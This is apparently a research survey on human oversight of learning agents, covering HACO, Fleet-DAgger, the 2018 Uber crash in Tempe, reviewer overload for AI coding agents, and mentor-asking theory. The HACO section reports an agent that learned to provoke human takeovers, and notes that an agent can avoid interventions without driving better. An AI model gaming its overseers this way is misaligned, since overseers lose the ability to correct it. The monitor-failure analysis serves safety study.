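Another way to save human time is to make the agent itself try to avoid takeovers. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, did this with a method called HACO. A person sat at a steering wheel with pedals while an agent drove a simulated car through traffic, and took over when danger approached. The agent received no reward from the simulator. It learned to rate the person's action above the action it replaced, to vary its driving while the person left it alone, and to keep down an intervention cost:

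cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the person's action

An action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The agent receives a penalty only at the first step of a takeover. The penalty is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Without this cost, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road. It had learned to provoke takeovers because they produced highly rated actions, and in tests without a person it never reached its destination. A fixed cost of 1 per takeover also failed, because people react late. By the time the person grabs the wheel, the agent may already be steering back to safety, so a fixed cost can penalize the correct action. The agent trained this way stayed at the starting point. Li and colleagues ran each variant only once.

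HACO thus deliberately teaches the agent to avoid interventions, the behavior Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. This is reasonable as long as the only way to avoid a takeover is to drive as the person wishes. But if the person cannot see some kinds of bad driving, the agent can avoid takeovers without improving.

Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of them, or 28 per cent. The finished agent reached its destination in 83 per cent of tests on unfamiliar roads. Frequent short takeovers worked better than rare long ones, which gave a success rate of only 40 per cent. This fits Luo and colleagues' advice to keep corrections specific.

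HACO had about 30 collisions during training. The best ordinary RL method reached almost the same test success, 82 per cent, but had about 2,768 collisions. Most of this difference comes from the length of training, since the RL agent needed a million steps. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had one collision and the RL agent 2.8. The person reduced the collision rate by nearly two thirds, and the agent's faster learning shortened the training. HG-DAgger had only 38 collisions, but its policy then succeeded in just 4 per cent of tests, so safe training does not imply a competent agent.

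### One person and several robots

With robot-gated control, one person can serve several robots, and the robots can share what they learn from each correction. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose a measure of how well such a fleet uses its supervisors:

return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

In their experiments, Hoque and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each completed task and counted human time in hundreds of steps. Suppose one person supervises ten robots for 1,000 steps. Under one rule for sending queries, the robots complete 200 tasks and the person helps for 900 steps, so the return is 1/10 × 200 ÷ (1 + 9) = 2. Under a stricter rule, they complete 180 tasks with 300 steps of help, and the return is 1/10 × 180 ÷ (1 + 3) = 4.5. The stricter rule would score the same if the 20 missing tasks had ended in crashes,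 because accidents lower the return only through lost work and the time people spend clearing up. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical fleet might need another objective, such as minimising violations.

Their simulation of 100 walking humanoids shows how much more supervision robots need early in training. A supervisor needed five steps to set a fallen robot upright. Over 10,000 steps, robots trained only on recorded demonstrations fell 11,925 times, which took nearly 60,000 steps of supervision, or six supervisors working without a break. Robots that had also learned from interventions fell 289 times, which took about 1,450 steps. At these rates, one supervisor could pick up 17 of the first group or almost 700 of the second. A company that bases its staffing on trained robots will have far too few supervisors during training. When Hoque and colleagues gave a single supervisor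 100 robots that were still learning, the robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them, and the highest return came with ten supervisors.

These figures are optimistic because the supervisors were programs that switched between robots instantly and always understood the situation. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the new allocation method beat the alternatives only by a small margin. People often pushed a block in different but equally good ways. The policy learned from these mixed examples, so it seemed uncertain in places where it needed no help.

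The allocation method is also designed more for output than for preventing failures. It gives priority to robots that have already failed, then to uncertain ones, and only then to those at risk of failing. Early in training it leaves failed robots where they are, so that supervisors can spend their time teaching. This is sensible only when a failed robot isn't a hazard, as with a humanoid lying on a floor. A car stopped across a railway line would need attention immediately.

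### The method in 2026

HIL-SERL has become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a successor with it and with HG-DAgger on five tasks using a real robot arm. Training still begins with 20 human demonstrations and continues with a person correcting the arm through a SpaceMouse. One measure of success is how much the person intervenes.

Other researchers have used corrections to fine-tune vision-language-action models, larger models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several of these systems. One, HAPO, uses interventions to steer the model away from unsatisfactory motions. Another, RaC, learns from human corrections how to recover during long tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* objects that the RL systems must learn each task from beginning to end, without separating its stages, and do not explicitly deal with changes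 in what the cameras see. If RL had to learn only the difficult stage, where the parts touch, a person would presumably have less to watch.

### Harm that comes faster than a person can react

All these methods assume that a person can act in time. In the Jenga task from the HIL-SERL study, published in *Science Robotics*, the arm swings a whip to knock one block out of a tower without toppling it. The whip moves too fast for anyone to correct a stroke, so Luo and colleagues used 30 recorded demonstrations and no live corrections, and the arm learned the rest by trial and error. It reached 100 per cent success, but the operator did not prevent the failures along the way, which were acceptable because somebody could rebuild the tower.

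In tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller limited the commands that the policy could give, so that the arm could try random movements without pressing too hard. Such a limit acts faster than a human operator and does not depend on anyone's attention. A lapse of attention during a road test in Tempe in 2018 had fatal results. Like any hand-written rule, though, the limit covers only the dangers that engineers have foreseen.

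Li and colleagues worked in a simulator because of the risk to the people taking part. They also derived an upper limit on the expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less:

expected failures ≤ [ε + κ + γ × ε² × K ÷ (1 − γ)] ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ε is roughly the chance per step that the person takes an unsafe action, κ is the chance that the person fails to stop an unsafe action by the agent, and K is the range of actions the person tolerates. Their discount factor γ is 0.99, so the sum covers roughly the next 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving. If ε is 0.0001, κ is 0.001 and K is 1, the limit is 0.11 failures in those ten seconds. If κ rises to 0.01, the limit rises to about one failure.

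Slow reactions raise κ directly. HACO ran at about ten steps a second, so a person who needs one second to respond lets ten actions through. At 54 kilometres an hour the car travels 15 metres in that time, too far if a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The person can compensate only by taking over before the agent has made a mistake. The drivers in the experiment typically did this by slowing the car down, and the agent learned the habit, driving slowly and often giving way at junctions.

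## A person who only watches: the fatal road test in Tempe in 2018

A supervisor can also fail when there is enough time to act. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a self-driving car. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed, but the operator was looking down towards her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

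The car ran the same version of Uber's software as the company's other test Volvos, and the software did not update itself during the drive. Instead, engineers used recordings from test drives to improve later versions. Uber was still developing the system while testing it on public roads, where its mistakes could kill people.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was on its second lap of an 18-kilometre test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles.

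| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71 | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 | Software changes this to an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
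| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it |
| About 1 | – | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 | Warning sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | Operator turns the wheel |

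The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It also assumed that unknown objects stood still. Even a correct classification might not have helped immediately, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

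The car did not brake hard 1.2 seconds before impact because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, known as action suppression, to stop false alarms from causing unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The delay applied to any emergency that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. The design relied on the operator to take over during the delay, but the car did not signal to her that it had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it slowed gently, although harder braking would have softened the impact, and sounded a warning that came too late for the operator to prevent the collision.

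### The missing protection

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but an independent test on a closed track, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, also found that a standard XC90 would have avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

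An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash as well. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg, with a clear view ahead. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That limit is cautious, because a car braking that hard from 72 kilometres an hour stops in about 22 metres, which would have left the operator about 2.6 seconds to react. However, people who supervise an automated car tend to react more slowly than ordinary drivers, so even an attentive operator would have had little time to spare. The human-factors website Visual Expert notes that their reactions slow further the longer the automation has been driving.

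### Findings on the operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. According to phone records, it was streaming a television programme. She was supposed to watch the road constantly, but she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

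The investigators also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures to stop them relying too much on the software. They attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. It trained operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, but the software it was testing could not reliably predict such crossings. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

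Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. This allowed the company to run more cars. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her to put the phone away.

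Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. These checks usually followed a report of misconduct, so the number of operators who broke the rule may have been much higher. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

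### Why rare failures are hard to watch for

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated radar operators. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, describes the vigilance decrement, a decline over time in how well people detect and respond to infrequent events. Most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and it is more likely when the task demands little and the events are rare. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds that a driver in this state is likely to stop monitoring and do something else.

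Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested this with people in a simulated automated car, who had to watch the road for hazards that the automation might miss. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and tended to react more slowly.

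Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reported a follow-up experiment, also in a simulator, in which drivers' ability to react to such hazards fell by up to 21 per cent after 40 minutes. The Tempe operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes. But a simulator cannot reproduce months of uneventful work, and the participants knew they were supposed to look for hazards.

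The vigilance decrement develops within one session, so it cannot fully explain the crash. The operator's phone was already streaming at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means inadequate monitoring of an automatic system, usually because the system seldom fails. Complacency can build up over many sessions, and she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Nobody can prove what she was thinking, and watching television at the wheel was also a deliberate breach of the rules. Still, Uber caught 18 other operators using phones, which suggests that the problem was not confined to one person.

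Operators learn little about rare dangers from experience. If the software makes a mistake that requires a takeover once in every 1,000 laps, an operator who completes 73 laps has a 93 per cent chance of never seeing one. Each lap without such a mistake makes watching seem less necessary and gives the operator no practice in taking over.

Better software can therefore lead to more crashes, at least for a while. The number of crashes depends on both the software and the operator:

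crashes = dangerous mistakes by the software × share that the operator misses

Suppose the software makes ten dangerous mistakes per million kilometres and the operator misses 10 per cent of them, causing one crash on average. If engineers reduce the mistakes to four but the operator relaxes and misses 30 per cent, the average rises to 1.2 crashes. The Atari researchers had a similar difficulty, because as their agent improved it produced fewer catastrophes for the Blocker to learn from.

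### When a reviewer has too much to do

Unlike the Tempe operator, who had too little to do, a person who approves every action of a fast AI system may have too much to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. The person then approves actions without properly checking them, which can go unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what this does to safety. An AI coding agent proposes actions such as deleting files or publishing software. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. A lower threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one is:

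reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent. If C is 25, reliability is 100 per cent at the 25th review, 80 per cent at the 35th and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

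Suppose the agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. The guard can be set to send 10, 25, 50 or all 100 to the reviewer, with the dangerous ones evenly spaced among them.

| Actions sent | Dangerous actions among them | Missed by the guard | Missed by the reviewer (average) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 25 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
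| 50 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Safety improves as the reviewer sees more of the dangerous actions, then worsens because harmless ones use up the reviewer's attention. The best setting here is 50, twice the reviewer's capacity. Some fatigue is acceptable if the extra reviews catch enough dangerous actions.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. Of the 125, 83 needed approval or should have been blocked. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones still got through, compared with 57 per cent when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 per cent of the actions, and 22 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39 per cent when the guard sent everything. The totals are high partly because the guard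 was poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. To send the reviewer every dangerous action, it had to send nearly all the safe ones too.

The risk scores came from fixed rules and a real language model, but the reviewer's fatigue was assumed. No human reviewers took part, and nobody fitted the slope of 0.02 or the floor of 0.2 to human behaviour. Turan acknowledges that safety rises and then falls because the model assumes growing fatigue. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, which would make the results worse, but they recover during breaks, which the formula leaves out.

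The fall in safety also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end would not reduce safety. A company that reviews a day's recordings can put them in this order, but a guard cannot because it handles actions as they arrive. The order of review also matters to staff who answer alerts about AI training runs.

The formula does not account for boredom. The Tempe operator had taken control only once since the car entered the public road, so a model that counts only the cases a person has handled would rate her as perfectly reliable. Sending a reviewer fewer cases may prevent the inattention that comes from handling too many, but encourage the kind that comes from boredom.

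### Ways to keep a supervisor attentive

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera that tracked the operator's gaze. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report. If a chime had sounded after three seconds in Tempe, the operator would have looked up about three seconds before impact, with a little under two seconds left to start braking. Earlier chimes might have helped more, since seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. But a gaze camera cannot detect whether someone facing the road is paying attention to it.

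Uber also went back to two people in each car, as its competitor Cruise already had, according to Fortune (2019). If each person independently misses 20 per cent of hazards, both miss only 4 per cent. But two people on the same dull route may lose concentration together, and the benefit shrinks if one is busy with a tablet. A second person also doubles the hours of human work.

Shorter shifts help with tiredness but do less for vigilance. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving and later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a required break after two. If most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 15 minutes, a break after two hours comes far too late to prevent it. The NTSB found no evidence that the operator was fatigued.

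A company could also give the supervisor more to notice. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* examines messages to the driver as a way to relieve the monotony of partially automated driving. A company could also stage test events, such as a simulated fault that the operator must report. Events would then be less rare, and the company could detect inattention before a crash by tracking the share of tests that operators missed. But operators may learn to recognise the tests, and a test that causes sudden braking in traffic is itself dangerous.

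Robotaxi companies have since moved some supervisors out of the driver's seat. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring the car from the front passenger seat. Waymo carries passengers with no supervisor on board, and its cars can request guidance from remote staff while the software continues to drive. Waymo's arrangement resembles robot-gated control and spares people from watching an uneventful road for hours. But remote staff can help only with problems that the software recognises early enough. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote supervisor to assess the situation and respond.

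## An agent that asks a mentor before unfamiliar steps

An agent could ask a person, called a mentor, for a safe choice before every unfamiliar step and copy it, even when the agent has noticed no danger. A car that waits until it recognises an emergency will often call for help too late. Robots under robot-gated control also send queries in unfamiliar states, but nothing guarantees that a query will come before a disaster. Theorists have tried to work out when such a guarantee is possible and how many questions it requires.

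A mentor has to avoid dangerous actions, whereas the Atari overseer had to recognise a catastrophic move when the agent proposed it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prefer to have a person block the agent's actions if that person can recognise every risky one. In a complex environment, though, they expect people to avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and they expect that the same people may not see the danger when a machine proposes one. For example, a cook who would never think of mixing two particular cleaning products is a safe mentor in that respect, even if they would approve the mixture when asked.

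### Learning without second chances

Most proofs that a learning method works assume the agent can recover from any mistake. Some assume it can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Others assume someone returns the agent to the start after each attempt. An Atari game meets the second condition because it can be restarted, but a robot that falls into a pond and can't get out meets neither.

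An agent that learns alone has no guarantee of doing well if some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions. In the first world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a trap where the reward is zero forever. In the second, the actions swap roles. An agent that does not know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and any rule it follows will do badly in at least one of them.

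Cohen and colleagues proved a broader result about agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal". In any environment that a computer could simulate, the policy of such an agent eventually becomes as good as the best possible policy from wherever the agent then is:

best possible value from here − value of the agent's policy from here → 0

Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this low standard, because no other policy would do better there. Yet Cohen and colleagues show that, under one further assumption, any agent that meets it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become permanently unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world an agent can lose every means of self-destruction only by losing most of its other abilities too.

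The proof assumes that the agent must do well in every computable environment. Suppose a robot has jumped off a wall 50 times and gained nothing. It cannot rule out being in a world where a 51st jump brings the maximum reward for ever. To be optimal in that world too, it has to jump again, and the same argument then applies to the 52nd jump. The agent therefore tries every course of action infinitely often. If each jump carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

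The theorem also assumes No Heaven, meaning that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, and it doesn't imply any danger to a program that can only play chess, because no chess move destroys the player. Practical robots don't have to be optimal in every computable world, so the result is mainly a reason to give agents a different goal.

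An agent can instead weigh probabilities and stop exploring when the odds are poor. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. After the second action has failed at step 100, the agent estimates only a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give a reward, too low to justify losing 0.5 on another try. Such an agent avoids pointless risks but may miss something good. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

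### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made survival itself the goal. In each round the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, in which case it does what the mentor would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Over T rounds, the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs:

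chance of avoiding catastrophe = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Learning theory usually sums payoffs, which hides how small risks accumulate over many rounds. Suppose an agent's payoff in each round is its chance of getting through that round. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 10,000 rounds, it earns 9,990 in total, or 99.9 per cent of the maximum. But its chance of getting through all 10,000 rounds is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, which is less than 0.01 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance, it needs a payoff of 0.999999 per round, which means a one-in-a-million risk of failure each time.

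Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor. The regret R is the difference between their chances of avoiding catastrophe, where m₁ is the payoff that the mentor's action would have had in round 1, and so on:

R = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

If Q is the number of questions the agent asks, the two aims are:

expected R → 0 and expected Q ÷ T → 0, as T → ∞

If the run is long enough, the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe throughout, and it asks the mentor for help in only a tiny share of rounds. The number of questions may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, an agent that asks 1,000 questions in 10,000 rounds and 10,000 questions in a million rounds has cut its rate from 10 to 1 per cent.

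The total risk can shrink as the run gets longer, even though every extra round adds some risk, because the agent is given T in advance and sets its level of caution to match. A robot due to make a million moves is more careful from the first move than one due to make a thousand.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

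### Why a few questions may not be enough

To use an answer in more than one place, the agent needs some connection between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, that action is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|payoff here of the mentor's action here − payoff here of the mentor's action there| ≤ L × distance between here and there

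L is a constant. If the garden robot's owner turned left at one spot beside the pond, turning left a centimetre further on is almost as safe.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose question rate falls to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, the highest possible value. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. In general, an agent can rule out such failures only if it keeps asking at a rate that does not fall to zero.

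The proof constructs such an environment. Each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into equal sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe there, so the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the rest. The other action is slightly dangerous, and the danger is greatest in the middle of the section.

Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, so the wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, which account for about 900,000 rounds, and about half of these guesses are wrong. The agent therefore takes a one-in-40,000 risk about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving is about 0.001 per cent.

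An agent that asked 10,000 questions, one per section, would be safe in this environment. If the pattern were finer, with 100,000 sections, the same agent would survive only about a third of the time, and in longer runs the chance can fall towards zero. But if there were as many sections as rounds, the wrong actions would be so mild that even an agent that always chose wrongly would survive about 78 per cent of the time. To defeat the agent, the number of sections has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of rounds. Such a number always exists in a long enough run if the question rate falls to zero.

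### When a few questions are enough

The proof relies on the mentor's behaviour being able to follow any pattern. Real mentors are more regular, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is not too varied.

The VC dimension, one measure of variety, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. For example, suppose the class contains all rules of the form "stop if the pond is nearer than x metres". At any single distance, some of these rules stop the robot and others let it drive on. But no rule stops the robot at two metres and lets it drive on at one metre, so the VC dimension is 1. The pattern with 10,000 sections has a VC dimension of 10,000, and the proof needs ever larger patterns as the run gets longer.

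A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated, meaning that no group of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be in a uniform random draw. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure equal to the number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of situations can force on the best learner. Ordinary online learning succeeds under the same two conditions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that class when mistakes are catastrophic, if it can ask for help.

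Their algorithm combines imitation of the mentor with a check for unfamiliar situations. It gives each candidate policy a weight. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose the action this policy proposes. If that situation differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's choice and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

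The agent compares the action as well as the place. Suppose the garden robot is on a familiar stretch of gravel and proposes to turn left, but its owner has always turned right there. If the nearest spot where the owner turned left is three metres away and the threshold is one metre, the robot asks.

The imitation limits the number of mistakes and the alarm limits the cost of each one. Because the agent acts alone only when it is close to a stored answer, a mistake can cost at most L times the threshold, and so:

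extra chance of catastrophe ≤ number of mistakes × L × threshold

With 50 mistakes, an L of 0.1 per metre and a threshold of one centimetre, the limit is 0.05. With a smaller threshold, the agent is safer but it asks more questions. Plaut and colleagues show how to shrink the threshold as T grows so that regret and the question rate both approach zero.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

This model compares the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent has reached, so the regret may not reflect the mistake that led there. Suppose the robot follows a pleasant path to a slope from which every move ends in the pond. Its owner could do no better there, so both products are zero and so is the regret. The agent therefore passes the test unless the designers count stepping onto the slope as the catastrophe.

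Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, close this gap by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point:

regret = expected total reward in the mentor's run − expected total reward in the agent's run

The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Nobody resets it, and it may never see the same state twice. If the mentor's first step leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the agent's leads to one that gives 0 for ever, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1. Under the same conditions on the class of policies, a version of the 2024 algorithm makes both the average regret per step and the question rate approach zero in the long run.

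Here local generalization applies to what happens next. The action that the mentor chose in a similar state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. A departure from the mentor's course could cost the agent everything it might have earned in the rest of the run, which is at most 1 per step. Plaut and colleagues prove that:

regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × regret in avoiding catastrophe

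Here the second regret is a sum of shortfalls rather than a difference between products. If it averages 0.001 per step over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 units of reward, or 0.1 per cent of the maximum possible.

Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. But the long run may be very long. The proven limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to:

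T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Here n is the number of dimensions, which is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. The agent needs answers spread across the whole space. Spacing them 10 centimetres apart takes about ten answers along a one-metre line, 100 on a square metre, and ten billion in a ten-dimensional space with one-metre sides. Without the constant factors in the formula, the limits are as follows.

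| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run needed for a 1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a list of policies that takes a lot of computation to produce.

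### Other rules for when to ask

An agent can also decide whether to ask by assuming the worst about its plans. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a collection of world-models, each with a probability. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, such as 0.95. It then rates each plan by its worst result in any of these models and chooses the plan with the best rating.

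To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates the reward that the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor when this estimate exceeds its own pessimistic rating by more than a random margin, or when every plan has a rating of zero.

The agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. Let E be some event that has never happened. If the agent's collection is broad enough, it includes a model that matches the real world in every respect, except that all reward stops for ever once E happens. As long as the agent takes this model into account, any plan that causes E immediately gets a rating of zero. This leads to the following limit, where w is the probability that the agent gives this model at the start:

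chance that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) ÷ w

If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a limit of 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising β to 0.99999 lowers the limit to 0.01. Strong protection against unlikely dangers therefore requires extreme pessimism, though Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could help by raising the probability of the true model. The limit does not cover events that the mentor causes.

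The agent still ends up performing at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks a question falls to zero. The main obstacle is the computation needed to keep track of far too many models, and Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning requires less skill from the mentor, who must never enter a trap but needs only a small chance of taking the best action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor. It draws one and follows the best policy for it, but acts alone only if the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. Otherwise it lets the mentor act.

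A mediocre mentor is therefore good enough. If an owner picks at random among the dry moves, the robot can learn which moves are safe and then find the shortest route itself. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance, whereas Plaut and colleagues promise only that theirs will match the mentor.

The agent also needs to ask its mentor fewer questions. The number of questions grows in proportion to the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, so increasing the horizon from 10,000 to 100 million steps increases the questions only tenfold. But the proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the bounds worsen quickly as hypotheses are added. A robot with a camera does not fit this model well, because it will almost never see the same image twice.

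Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, offer a method that runs on an ordinary computer. It is for separate decisions that do not affect one another, such as how to angle a fork to pick up a piece of food. For each action, the program calculates the highest and lowest plausible reward, and it favours the action with the highest upper estimate. If the two estimates for this action differ by Δ or more, the program asks an expert. As long as the true rewards lie within the estimates, it never acts alone in a way that is more than Δ worse than the best choice. The number of questions is at most:

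10 × d × B ÷ Δ²

Here d is the number of features and B is a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds. Halving Δ allows up to four times as many questions.

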